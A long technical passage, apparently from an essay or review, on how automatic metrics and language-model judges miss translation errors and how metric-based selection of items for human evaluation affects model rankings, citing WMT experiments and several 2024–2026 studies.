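Re-ranking, in which a system generates several translations and outputs the one with the best metric score, has the same effect as fixing only the failures that the metric detects. Suppose that 20% of a system's translations contain an error that lowers the score and, independently, 5% contain an error that does not. If the system re-ranks four candidates whose errors are independent, the output contains an error that lowers the score only if all four do, which happens in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of cases. Errors that do not lower the score still occur in 5% of outputs.

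The system has improved from 25 errors per 100 translations to 5.16. But the metric detected 20 of the original 25 errors (80%) and now detects only 0.16 of the 5.16 (3%). In practice the candidates often share errors, so the detection rate would fall less. Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment with 100 candidates suggests that the outcome can also be worse than this example in one respect, because choosing with COMET left more wrong numbers than choosing with BLEU or chrF++.

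The WMT organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. Training a system to raise its metric score can have the same effect. To measure this effect, Lavie and colleagues recalculated how well metrics agreed with people after leaving out the systems that might have been tuned to a metric. The soft pairwise accuracy of a widely used version of COMET rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The accuracy of chrF and GPT-4.1, which developers were less likely to have tuned their systems to, changed by less than 0.01. Leaving out systems also changes how hard the remaining ones are to rank, but that alone would not easily explain why the COMET family gained so much more. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

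### Judges from the same model family

A judge may also share mistakes with a system because both come from the same language model. He et al. fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia passages, then used the original GPT-2 models to score the results by log-probability, where a higher value means more probable text. The original small model scored text from its own fine-tuned version at −21.1 and text from each of the two larger fine-tuned models at about −24.4. Larger models usually write better, and OPT-2.7b, a judge from another model family, ranked the largest model's text first.

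In summarisation, judges based on the language models BART and T5 showed the same preference, scoring summaries from their own base models much higher. The effect was weaker when the judge also used a reference summary. This preference could hide failures, because if a model is likely to write a certain wrong sentence, a judge built on the same model will probably assign that sentence a high probability too.

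Today's judges usually respond to a prompt with a score instead of calculating the probability of the text, so the size of the bias in these experiments is weak evidence of the size of theirs. A judge and the system it scores can still share a model, as when a GPT-4 judge ranks a GPT-4 system. In 2025, one team entered the same Gemma-based model in both WMT's translation task and its metrics task, so the model graded its own translations. An evaluator can avoid this by using a judge from a different model family, although different families may miss some of the same errors.

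### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers usually report how well a metric agrees with human scores overall. This average can be high even when the metric misses every failure of one kind. Suppose that people give 990 of 1,000 translations scores that average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and the metric reproduces all of them exactly. The other 10 translations contain a wrong dose. People give each of them 20, but the metric gives them 80. The metric's scores have a variance of 99, the human scores have a variance of 134.6, and the covariance is 99, so the correlation is

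99 / √(99 × 134.6) = 0.86.

Most evaluators would be delighted with 0.86, yet the metric's sensitivity to wrong doses is zero.

A metric's correlation with human scores can hardly change even when the metric becomes more sensitive to particular errors. When Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET, the new versions penalised wrong numbers and names more heavily, but their average correlation with human scores for whole systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's.

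Correlations for whole systems are especially misleading here because they average over hundreds of outputs, while a selector decides on one output at a time. In 2025, GPT-4.1 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems, 0.849. But in Lavie and colleagues' comparisons of two translations of the same text, its scores matched human judgments of which was better, or whether they were equal, only 49% of the time. chrF's scores matched 55% of the time, although chrF was worse at ranking systems.

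### Testing a metric with planted errors

An evaluator can measure a metric's sensitivity to known kinds of error before using it to select outputs. The test follows the experiments of Amrhein and Sennrich and of He and colleagues, but counts how many deliberately damaged outputs score below the intended cut-off.

1. Fix the metric, its version, the cut-off and whether it will have references. If the budget determines the cut-off, estimate it from a trial run on ordinary outputs.
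2. Collect outputs that people have judged to be good and that the metric accepts. They should come from the models under evaluation, since human translations may score differently.
3. Make copies with one planted error each. Change a number or a name, delete a sentence, add a fluent but irrelevant one, or replace the output with a translation into a related language. Have someone check a sample of the copies, because some deletions do no harm.
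4. Make other copies with harmless changes, such as a correct rewording. If the metric flags these as often as the damaged copies, it is reacting to the change and not to the error.
5. Score all the copies and calculate the share of damaged ones that the metric flags, separately for each kind of error.
6. Repeat this for each language, domain and model.

Suppose the metric flags 90 of 100 outputs with a missing sentence and 20 of 100 with a changed number. The overall rate of 55% would not be useful, because it depends on having planted both errors equally often. The 95% confidence interval for changed numbers would be about 13% to 29%, so 100 copies are enough to show that the metric can't be relied on to catch this error. Testing five kinds of error in three languages, two domains and four models would take 12,000 damaged copies at 100 per combination, but a program can make and score most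 of them.

Testing each model separately matters because the same planted error may push one system's output below the cut-off but leave another's above it. This can happen when the second system uses the metric for re-ranking, since its outputs then start with higher scores.

Harmless changes can also expose unfair treatment. GAMBIT+, another of the 2025 challenge sets, contains pairs of translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of a person identified by occupation, where the source leaves the gender open. All the metrics in its analysis scored the two versions differently, with average gaps ranging from under 4% to over 100%, and most scored the masculine version higher. If both versions contained the same error, using such a metric might mean that the masculine one is accepted and only the feminine one goes to human judges.

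If a metric has low sensitivity to one kind of error, the evaluator can add a separate check for it. Language identification can catch output in the wrong language, and a simple program can compare the numbers in the source and the output. Amrhein and Sennrich's program wrongly reported about 3% of numbers as mismatches, for example when a translation correctly turned "3 pm" into "15:00". The evaluator can instead retrain the metric, but then has to test it with different planted errors from those used in training.

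Planted errors can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. An evaluator who had tested for Spanish in place of Italian could still have missed Serbian in the wrong script. To cover more kinds of failure, WMT invites outside teams to build challenge sets, which the organisers mix into the main test data, according to WMT's *Task description*. But each team still has to suspect a weakness before it can test for it.

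Amrhein and Sennrich let the metric choose among many candidate translations. This requires less guessing, because people can read the chosen translations without knowing which errors to look for. Besides the wrong numbers and names, Amrhein and Sennrich noticed reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words, but they did not measure how common these were. The method also shows only what the metric scores highly among one model's candidates, so the evaluator still has to read some of the accepted outputs of the models under evaluation.

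## Low scores, disagreement or discrimination: choosing items for human judgement

When evaluators compare several models, each item has one metric score per model, and a selector combines these scores into a single number, the item's utility. The obvious rule is to choose the items with the lowest scores. But the metric gives some serious errors high scores, so an evaluator might instead choose items on which the models' scores differ, or items that separate models of similar ability. Zouhar and colleagues tested all these kinds of rules. Most of them give low utility to items on which every model scores well, and failures that the metric misses often produce such items.

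### Formulas for four selectors

Let *s*ₘ(*x*) be the metric's score for model *m* on item *x*, and let *M* be the number of models. The item's average score is

*s̄*(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *s*ₘ(*x*).

The lowest-average selector treats items with low scores as difficult and takes them first. Its utility is the average with the sign reversed:

*U*(*x*) = −*s̄*(*x*).

The variance selector takes the items on which the models' scores lie furthest apart:

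*U*(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*s*ₘ(*x*) − *s̄*(*x*))².

Zouhar and colleagues write this formula with their negated average in place of *s̄*(*x*). Taken literally, their version would add the mean to each score instead of subtracting it, so the formula above uses the ordinary mean.

A third selector, which they call metric consistency, looks for items that rank the models in the same order as the metric does on the whole test set. If *S*ₘ is the sum of model *m*'s metric scores over all items, then

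*U*(*x*) = ρ( (*s*₁(*x*), …, *s*_M(*x*)), (*S*₁, …, *S*_M) ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when they are reversed.

The diversity selector doesn't need a quality metric. It compares the texts that the models wrote and takes the items on which they are least alike. With *o*ₘ(*x*) for model *m*'s output,

*U*(*x*) = −(1/*M*²) Σₘ Σₙ sim(*o*ₘ(*x*), *o*ₙ(*x*)).

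Zouhar and colleagues mainly measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Counting shared words or character sequences also works, and the choice of measure made little difference in their tests.

### A failure that three selectors miss

An invented example shows how these rules affect a hidden failure. It has three models, four items and a budget for people to judge two of the items.

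| Item | Metric score of A | Metric score of B | Metric score of C | Average | Variance | Correlation with metric's overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | undefined |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.87 |

People would give every output the same score as the metric, except Model C's output on item 1. That output contains a serious error, and they would give it 0.1.

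The lowest-average selector picks items 2 and 3. On these, people score A at 0.35 on average, B at 0.50 and C at 0.65, so C comes first. The variance selector picks items 3 and 4, where the averages are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85, and C comes first again. Metric consistency picks the same two items as variance. (The correlation is undefined for items 1 and 2 because all three scores are equal, and a program would have to count it as zero or skip the item.)

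If people judged all four items, A would average 0.575, B 0.65 and C 0.55, so C would come last. Choosing two items at random would do better than any of these selectors. Three of the six possible pairs include item 1, and C comes last in each of them, so random selection correctly ranks C last half the time.

A better metric would improve only some of the selectors. Suppose the metric had also given C's output 0.1. The variance of item 1 would rise to 0.142, the highest of the four, so the variance selector would pick it. But the item's average would fall only to 0.63, still higher than the averages of items 2 and 3. The lowest-average selector would therefore leave item 1 out even though the metric had detected the error, because the two high scores offset the low one. This problem gets worse with more models. With 19, a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 for one model lowers the item's average by only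 0.04.

Metric consistency has a different problem with failures that the metric detects. In a large test set, one item hardly affects the overall ranking. If C is the best model overall and B the second best, an item on which A, B and C score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a correlation of −0.87 with that ranking and goes to the bottom of the list. An evaluator using this selector would therefore tend to miss a good model's unexpected failures, even when the metric scores them correctly.

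### When diversity would pick the item

The diversity selector could pick item 1, depending on how C's output is wrong. Suppose that A and B translate the sentence in nearly the same words, with a similarity of 0.95, and C writes something unrelated, with a similarity of 0.40 to each of the others. An output's similarity to itself is 1, so the formula gives

−(3 + 2 × (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.40)) / 9 = −0.72.

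If C instead copies everything correctly except the dose of a drug, all three similarities may be about 0.95, and the utility falls to −0.97. An item with different but equally correct wordings, and similarities of 0.80, would have a utility of −0.87. The selector would choose that harmless item before the one with the wrong dose, but after the one with the unrelated text.

Selecting for diversity can therefore find some failures that the metric misses, such as fluent text that has nothing to do with the source, as long as only some of the models produce it. It is unlikely to find changed numbers or names, which barely alter an embedding, and it can't find an error that all the models make in the same words. It also uses part of the budget on differences in style.

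### Item response theory

Psychometricians developed item response theory to design tests for students. A question is useful for comparing two students if the better one is likely to answer it and the weaker one is not, and the theory describes this with a curve for each question. For text generation, Zouhar and colleagues use the same curve to predict the metric's score for model *m* on item *x*:

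*r̂* = *c*ₓ / (1 + exp(−*a*ₓ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ₓ))).

The model's ability is *θ*ₘ. The item's difficulty, *b*ₓ, is the ability at which a model reaches half of the item's highest possible score, *c*ₓ, which can be below 1 if, for example, the input is ambiguous. The discriminability, *a*ₓ, determines how steeply the curve rises around *b*ₓ.

Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 0.2, and an item has a difficulty of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. If *a*ₓ is 1, the curve predicts scores of 0.475 and 0.525, a difference of 0.05. If *a*ₓ is 5, it predicts 0.38 and 0.62, a difference of 0.24, so people need to judge far fewer such items to find out which model is better.

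A program estimates all of these values together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are close to the metric's actual scores. Some earlier methods first turned each score into right or wrong, with 0.5 as the boundary. Zouhar and colleagues fit the scores directly, because a boundary throws away the difference between 0.55 and 0.95. Their utility is then difficulty times discriminability:

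*U*(*x*) = *a*ₓ × *b*ₓ.

The fault in the metric carries over into these estimates because the fitting program never receives a human score. For item 1 in the example, it receives 0.9 three times. A curve that fits these scores reaches 0.9 and levels off at an ability lower than that of any of the three models, so the program will record item 1 as very easy. Abilities and difficulties are centred on zero, so a very easy item has a negative difficulty and, if its discriminability is positive, a negative utility. The selector therefore puts item 1 near the bottom of the list.

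Oddly, the product also makes the selector prefer, among easy items, those that separate the models less well. At a difficulty of −1, an item with a discriminability of 2 has a utility of −2, while one with a discriminability of 0.5 has a higher utility of −0.5.

Fitting the curves to human scores would remove the metric's error, but people still might not see item 1. If C does best on most other items, its score of 0.1 on item 1 contradicts a curve that rises with ability. The program would have to treat the score as noise or give the item a negative discriminability. That makes sense in a school test, where a question that only the best students get wrong is probably badly written. In an evaluation of a translation model, the same pattern may be a real failure.

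### The experiments on WMT23

Zouhar and colleagues tested the selectors on translations that people had already scored. Their main data come from nine language pairs of WMT's 2023 round, each with 12 to 17 systems and between about 500 and 1,100 items. Each selector chose between 5% and 50% of the items without seeing the human scores, using scores from the metric MetricX-23 (or, for diversity, the outputs themselves). They then ranked the systems by the human scores on the chosen items and compared this ranking with the human ranking on all items. For random selection, they averaged 100 draws.

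Their measure of success, soft pairwise accuracy, takes every pair of models in turn. For each pair, a permutation test compares the two models' human scores on the full test set, giving *p*_full, and on the subset, giving *p*_subset. These values are near 0 or near 1 when one model is clearly better and near 0.5 when the test can't tell. The accuracy is the average over all pairs of

1 − |*p*_full − *p*_subset|.

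If *p* is 0.02 on the full set and 0.30 on the subset, the pair scores 0.72, because the subset supports the same conclusion with less confidence. If the subset reverses the result, with *p* at 0.98, the pair scores only 0.04. Unlike an ordinary count of correctly ordered pairs, this measure doesn't treat a swap between two nearly equal models as a full error.

The table also includes the 2024 round, where each accuracy is an unweighted average over the ten language pairs for which Zouhar and colleagues list results.

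| Selector | Soft pairwise accuracy, 2023 | Items needed to match random, 2023 | Error in models' average scores, 2023 | Soft pairwise accuracy, 2024 | Language pairs below random, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.6% | 100% | 0.008 | 90.7% | – |
| Lowest average | 92.6% | 85.0% | 0.055 | 90.3% | 5 of 10 |
| Variance | 93.0% | 81.0% | 0.046 | 90.4% | 6 of 10 |
| Metric consistency | 93.4% | 71.4% | 0.031 | 90.7% | 6 of 10 |
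| Diversity | 93.0% | 76.8% | 0.036 | 91.2% | 2 of 10 |
| Item response theory | 92.6% | 87.2% | 0.028 | 90.9% | 4 of 10 |

All five selectors beat random selection in 2023, by 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy rises slowly as people judge more items, so even a gain this small can replace many judgements. To match the accuracy of a random sample of 200 items, metric consistency needs about 143 items, diversity 154 and the lowest average 170.

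According to the paper's abstract, only about 70% of the test data is needed to get the same result as the entire set. The experiment shows only that a selected subset can match a random subset about 1.4 times its size. An evaluator who judges 70% of a test set therefore cannot count on getting the same ranking as from the full set.

The saving in money may also be smaller than the saving in items, particularly for the lowest average. People tend to take longer to judge items with low metric scores (the correlation is 0.33), so 85% of the items can take more than 85% of the time. This is one reason Zouhar and colleagues advise against the lowest average, even though it did well when they selected whole documents (90.5%, compared with 87.2% for random selection).

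A repeat of the test used the summaries in SummEval, with G-Eval, a language-model judge, as the metric. Selecting items by metric consistency required 70.6% as many items as random selection, compared with 73.7% for lowest average and 99.5% for item response theory. The dataset has only 100 items, which is very few for estimating item response theory's three values per item.

### Where the advantage disappears

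In 2024, most selectors lost their advantage over random selection. Metric consistency, the best selector of 2023, did no better than random selection on average and did worse in six of ten language pairs. For English to Czech, variance reached 87.0%, compared with 90.3% for random selection. For English to Chinese, all five selectors did worse than random selection, and diversity did worst, with 84.3% against 87.9%. Results for a single language pair are noisy because each selector produces only one subset of each size, while the random figure averages 100 draws. But even averaged over the ten pairs, the selectors gained hardly anything, except perhaps diversity.

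Zouhar and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two years, but they show that the selectors depend on the quality of the metric. They repeated the selection with 25 metrics and grouped the results by how well each metric's scores correlated with human scores on individual outputs. With BLEU and chrF, the selected subsets were only as good as random ones or worse. BERTScore, which uses a language model but isn't trained on human scores, was good enough to help. Diversity is the exception because it doesn't use the metric, so they recommend it when the outputs exist but no reliable metric does.

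An evaluator can get much of the 2023 gain without a metric or model outputs. Zouhar and colleagues grouped the source texts by meaning and chose the most typical text from each group, which gave an accuracy of 92.3%. Selecting items by lowest average score and selecting them by item response theory both gave 92.6%.

The result for item response theory is also fragile because it depends on which quantity is used to choose items. Choosing by difficulty alone gave 89.0%, and choosing by discriminability alone gave 88.7%, both clearly below random selection. Only their product, at 92.6%, and Fisher information, at 92.5%, were better. Fisher information measures how much a score on the item would narrow down the estimate of a model's ability. Choosing the most discriminating items may therefore be worse than choosing items at random.

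Evaluators sometimes have to choose inputs before the models have produced any outputs, as WMT's organisers do when they pick difficult source texts. Zouhar and colleagues trained predictors that estimate an item's utility from its source text. Selecting by predicted diversity took 78.7% as many items as random selection, but selecting by lowest predicted average score took 106.9%. Evaluators can instead estimate difficulty by running a few known models, but if one of those models is also being evaluated, the test will contain items that are especially difficult for it, which gives its competitors an unfair advantage.

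### What agreement on rankings leaves out

The WMT23 test is a fair test of rankings because its reference ranking uses human scores for all items, including those that a selector left out. If hidden failures had been common enough to change the order of the models, the selectors would have lost accuracy. Rare failures, however, can stay hidden without changing the ranking. For example, one model might lead another by 1 point out of 100 on a test set of 1,000 items, despite getting a drug dose wrong on five of them. If people give each of those five outputs 10 instead of 90, this lowers the model's average by 5 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.4 points, so it would have led by 1.4 without the errors. A selector that leaves out all five items will still put the right model first and may have an excellent soft pairwise accuracy, even though nobody will have read the wrong doses.

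A control experiment by Zouhar and colleagues supports this. They replaced MetricX-23 with the human scores, which is impossible in practice but shows what a perfect metric would achieve. Accuracy went from 92.6% to 92.5% when selecting by lowest average score, and from 93.0% to 92.6% when selecting by variance. Since accuracy didn't improve even when the scores exposed every hidden failure, it can't be used to show that a selector finds failures. Selecting by metric consistency did raise accuracy, to 96.2%, but with human scores this method picks items that agree with the human ranking, which is what accuracy rewards.

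The errors in the average scores follow a similar pattern. With selection by lowest average, the models' mean human scores on the subset were off by 0.055, nearly seven times as much as with random selection. Selection by variance gave an error of 0.046. Zouhar and colleagues expected this and point out that evaluators who want a ranking rarely care about it. But an evaluator who publishes the average score or failure rate from such a subset will mislead readers, even if the ranking is good.

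The selectors also made the differences between models look more certain. WMT groups systems into clusters, where every system in one cluster is significantly better than those in the next. Random subsets gave 2.62 clusters on average and metric consistency gave 3.68. Zouhar and colleagues count this as a benefit because it allows more statistically supported claims. Those claims need caution, because the selection can favour one model. Suppose people consider two models equally good overall, and each is better by 10 points on half of the items. The metric identifies the better output 80% of the time and slightly favours the first model overall. Metric consistency then picks only items on which the metric prefers the first model. People will agree with the metric on 80% of these and disagree on 20%, so the first model will appear to lead by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. With enough items,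 this lead will be statistically significant, although the models are equal.

An evaluator who has an older test set with complete human scores can check whether a selector finds failures. The evaluator counts how many of the outputs in which people found a serious error are in the subset that the selector would have chosen, and compares this with a random subset of the same size. If 40 outputs failed, a random 20% of the items would include about 8 of them. A selector that includes 15 finds almost twice as many, but each kind of error has to be counted separately, because the selector may include most of the outputs with missing sentences and none of those with wrong numbers.

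### Selecting in rounds, and selecting by differences

Ruan and colleagues' method spreads the sample across all levels of predicted quality and uses human scores to update its predictions. It selects 10% of the items in each of five rounds. The first round uses one automatic metric to predict quality. After people judge the chosen items, a program learns to predict their scores from eight metrics, and the method sorts the remaining items by predicted human score for the next round. It also avoids items whose outputs resemble those already chosen.

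In tests on 16 datasets, the method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the full human rankings, compared with 0.68 for random selection of the same number of items. The method found the best system for 93% of the quality criteria that people had scored, while random selection found it for 76%. But these gains depend heavily on the settings. Four rounds gave a correlation of 0.76 and six gave 0.72. Starting with BERTScore instead of the chosen metric, MoverScore, gave 0.73, and dropping the rule against similar outputs gave 0.68, no better than random. When Zouhar and colleagues ran the method on WMT23, its soft pairwise accuracy was 91.2%, slightly below that of random selection. The method also requires people to finish each round before the next can begin, which is difficult when an outside company does the annotation.

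The method's sample includes high-scoring items, so it can contain hidden failures. But the method normally takes the item at a fixed position in each part of the sorted list, so the same data always give the same sample. An item with a hidden failure therefore has no inclusion probability in the usual sense, and an evaluator can't calculate how many similar items the sample has missed. Drawing one item at random from each part of the list would fix this.

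DiffUse (Ashury Tahan and colleagues, 2024), like diversity, starts from the differences between outputs. For each item, it lists the distances between the outputs of every pair of models, which gives 105 distances for 15 models. It then groups items with similar lists and has people judge items from each group, so the sample covers different patterns of disagreement instead of only the most extreme. In the WMT23 test, its accuracy was 92.4%, a little below plain diversity. Unlike plain diversity, it can also select items on which the outputs are nearly identical. This gives people some chance of seeing an error that all the models share, although one item may have to represent hundreds.

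*Metric Match* (2026) uses subset selection to measure how reliable a language-model judge is. It generates many random subsets and keeps the one where agreement between models is closest to their agreement on the full data. The paper proves that this beats random selection more than half the time, provided that subsets which represent agreement between models well also tend to represent agreement between models and people well. That condition may fail when the models share a blind spot. In a similar experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, choosing the best of 1,000 subsets according to MetricX-23 gave an accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 91.6% for a single random subset. Choosing by human scores instead gave 96.1%.

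### Tests from 2026

Newer tests also give reason to doubt that disagreement between models makes an item useful. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) compared ten selection methods on 18 speech and audio models, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni. It used the scores of 12 models to choose items, then tested how well those items predicted the other six models' scores on the full benchmark. For subsets of 10 to 200 items, the average correlation was 0.891 with random selection and 0.742 with selection by variance. Item response theory reached 0.892, practically the same as random selection. Taking equal numbers of items from ten levels of difficulty gave 0.902.

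Variance probably did poorly partly because of the experiment's set-up. The benchmark weights its 40 tasks equally, and random selection was balanced across tasks, but the variance selector took the highest-variance items regardless of task. Even so, variance selection hadn't reached a correlation of 0.90 with 1,000 items, while random selection reached it with 83.

The best methods grouped similar items and took one from each group. Anchor points, which groups items by the models' scores, reached 0.927. Another method, which also uses the meaning and sound of the inputs, reached 0.943. Grouping can catch hidden failures better than variance can, because items on which all models score well form their own groups, so the sample includes some of them. But the method takes the most typical item in each group, so it may miss items with rare failures.

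All these correlations measure agreement with the benchmark's own scores. Gan and colleagues also collected 776 ratings from users who had talked to one of seven models for ten minutes. The selected subsets and the full benchmark both had a correlation of only 0.85 with these ratings. Users complained about long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the benchmark did not emphasise. A subset that perfectly reproduced the benchmark's scores would have the same gap.

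In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate a model's average quality. They divided the outputs into ten groups by metric score and compared two ways of distributing human judgements among them. The first allocates judgements in proportion to group size. The second allocates more to groups where the metric's scores predict that human scores will vary a lot, and fewer where they predict little variation. If these predictions were accurate, the second method would be better, since judging many outputs that all deserve the same score adds little information.

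They tested this on 19 question-answering systems from a 2022 dataset in which people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Directing judgements to the uncertain groups reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the metric gave the top group of 100 answers scores close to 1, but people found that the evidence supported only 77% of them. Directing judgements to the uncertain groups sent 5 of these answers to people, whereas the proportional method would have sent 25.

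In this example, the metric's confidence can keep failures from human judges. The group contained about 23 unsupported answers. With 25 judgements, people are almost certain to find some of them. With 5, they have a 26% chance of finding none and concluding that the metric was right. Liu and colleagues also artificially changed the metric's confidence. Making it more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and making it less confident reduced the error in 20. An evaluator who uses a metric's uncertainty to distribute judgements should therefore spread them more evenly than the metric suggests.

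### Which selector suits which purpose

The best-supported way to estimate average quality is the proportional method that Liu and colleagues used as their baseline. People judge a random sample from each score group, and each group counts according to its size. Plain random sampling had a mean squared error 7% higher in one of their comparisons and almost three times as high in another. The proportional method also includes some of the highest-scoring outputs. The lowest-average and variance selectors are unsuitable for estimating average quality because they give most items no chance of being selected.

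For ranking models, Zouhar and colleagues recommend variance or metric consistency if there is a reliable metric, and diversity if there isn't. In their 2024 results, diversity looks like the safer choice in both cases. The saving is likely to vary by year, from nothing to perhaps a quarter of the judgements. For a new language or type of model, where nobody has checked the metric against human judgements, random selection needs few extra judgements by comparison and avoids the risk of merely reproducing the metric's own ranking.

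An evaluator looking for failures should sort individual outputs by score instead of averaging over models, because an average can hide even an error that the metric detects. Variance is useful for finding errors that only one or two models make, and diversity for finding outputs that differ greatly in content. None of these methods would have found a wrong dose in C's translation that the metric scored at 0.9. The evaluator therefore has to spend part of the budget on items drawn at random, whatever their scores. With money for 200 items, the evaluator might choose 150 with a selector and draw 50 at random from the rest. The two sets of human scores should be reported separately. If C comes first on the 150 and last on the 50, it is worth reading C's outputs on those 50 before publishing the ranking.

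## Skipping the outputs in which a metric finds no error

Some metrics list the errors in an output, so an evaluation can save money by having people read only the outputs in which the metric has found an error. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, measured how this cut-off would affect a translation evaluation. Professional translators had already annotated every segment, so the data include human judgements of the segments that the cut-off would have excluded.

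### Annotating with the metric's help

The English texts came from WMT's 2023 round and had 13 sets of German translations, 12 by machine translation systems and one by people. Each set had 207 segments, averaging 18 words, for a total of 2,691 translated segments. A version of GEMBA prompted GPT-4 to list the errors in each segment, without a reference translation, and to label them minor or major. Twenty-one professional translators saw these errors highlighted in the text. They could delete an error, change its severity or add others, and they scored each segment themselves from 0 to 100.

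Zouhar and his co-authors wanted a metric that marks too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a false alarm is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error. GEMBA marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the translators who saw its marks as hints ended up with 1.63. Annotators who worked without the hints marked only 0.45. The hints cut the time per segment only from 58 to 52 seconds, so a large time saving would have to come from skipping segments.

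GEMBA found no error in 23.8% of the segments. In about 88% of these, the translators added none either, and they gave such segments an average score of 95. Zouhar and colleagues simulated skipping either by giving a score of 100 to every segment in which GEMBA found no error, or by dropping the source segments for which it found no error in most of the translations. Each method saved almost 25% of the budget, about 52 segments per set, and changed the order of only one of the 78 pairs of systems.

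### The errors that skipping would lose

The translators added at least one error in the other 12% of the segments that GEMBA passed, which is roughly 77 segments (2,691 × 0.238 × 0.12), or 2.9% of the total. They added one error in 8% of the passed segments, two in 2%, and three or more in 2%, so skipping the passed segments would have lost at least 115 errors. The study doesn't report how serious these were. Of all the errors marked with the metric's help, 46% were major, and if that share also held here, about 50 of the lost errors would be major.

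Judged against the translators' final annotations, GEMBA was still sensitive. The study's table of edits implies that it had marked something in about 96% of the segments where they recorded an error. However, the translators had seen GEMBA's marks before making their own, so their annotations weren't an independent standard.

The ranking hardly changed because it depends on differences between the systems' average scores. The 77 segments amount to about six per set. If people would have given each of them 70, counting them as 100 raises a set's average by 6 × 30/207 = 0.9 points. Raising the segments that really were clean from 95 to 100 adds about another point. If every system gains the same two points, the ranking stays the same.

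If one system had three such segments and another had nine, skipping them would favour the second by 0.9 points. This could reverse the order of two nearly equal systems but not of two that are 5 points apart. The stable ranking therefore shows only that the lost errors were few or spread fairly evenly across systems.

### Whether the hints make people careless

The 12% figure is accurate only if the translators noticed the errors that GEMBA missed. A translator who sees no highlighted error may read less carefully, in which case the true figure would be higher.

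Zouhar and colleagues tested annotators for carelessness with attention checks, 12 for every 100 segments. They replaced part of a translation with nonsense, such as "squirrels are never", and left the nonsense unmarked. Each annotator judged both the damaged and the original version.

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Annotator marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
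| Annotator gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average score of the original version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

People with hints marked the planted error more often, which is evidence against the worry that they only look where the metric has marked errors. But they lowered the score less often, and the score determines the ranking. One possible reason is that they scored the originals almost 4 points lower on average than the group without hints did, perhaps because the highlighted errors made an acceptable translation look worse. Both groups gave the damaged versions an average of 52.6, so the gap between the two versions was smaller for the group with hints.

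These checks can't settle the question for skipped segments. The annotators with hints marked an average of 2.19 errors even in the original versions, so most of those versions probably had some highlighting, and people may read a translation with none more quickly. The planted errors were absurd, yet annotators with hints still left 29% of them unmarked. If the translators also found 71% of the real errors in the passed segments, the number of segments with a missed error would be 77/0.71 = 108, or 4% of the total. Even this may be too low, because real errors are usually harder to notice than the planted ones.

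The translators made as many edits at the end as at the beginning, so there was little sign that they came to rely on the metric more as they worked. They also reacted to the metric's mistakes, accepting 84% of the highlighted errors in the document before an attention check and 73% in the document after it.

The hints raised the correlation between different annotators' scores from 0.38 to 0.53. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign of higher quality. It may be, but two annotators who see the same highlighted errors can also agree because they both overlook errors that aren't highlighted.

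### What slower annotators find

Later studies give stronger reasons to think that the translators missed errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in news texts from the same WMT round, using the more detailed MQM scheme. Working from scratch, these translators found 2.7 times as many errors as the average of two automatic systems, one of which was GEMBA with GPT-4. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GEMBA marked more than three times as many errors as people without hints. Whether a metric marks too many or too few errors therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

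Riley and colleagues also gave annotators existing error marks to correct. For English to German, annotators who started from automatic marks added about twice as many errors as the systems had marked (202%). Those who reviewed their own earlier marks added 41% as many as they had first marked. So careful annotators find much of what a metric leaves out, but even they miss errors on a first reading.

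The automatic error marks still had some influence on annotators. When Riley and colleagues planted false marks in English to German translations, annotators left 24.8% of them unchanged. A few people accounted for much of this. One annotator kept 78.8% of the false marks, while the median was 13.5%. On balance the automatic marks helped, since annotations that started from them agreed better with annotations that people had checked twice.

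Time and skill seem to matter even more. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 2026) had new groups of people annotate English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024.

| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators, same scheme | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
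| Professional translators, more detailed scheme | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators used the same annotation scheme as WMT's annotators but found five times as many errors, so the scheme alone can't explain the difference. Some of the additional marks may be matters of taste, but the evaluators also found almost eight times as many major errors. The translators in the AI-assisted study spent under a minute per segment, which is closer to the pace of WMT's annotators than to that of the in-house evaluators. The languages and texts differ, so it would be wrong to multiply the 77 segments by eight, but the fact that the annotators added no error to a segment clearly doesn't show that it had none.

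### When the metric and the system share a model

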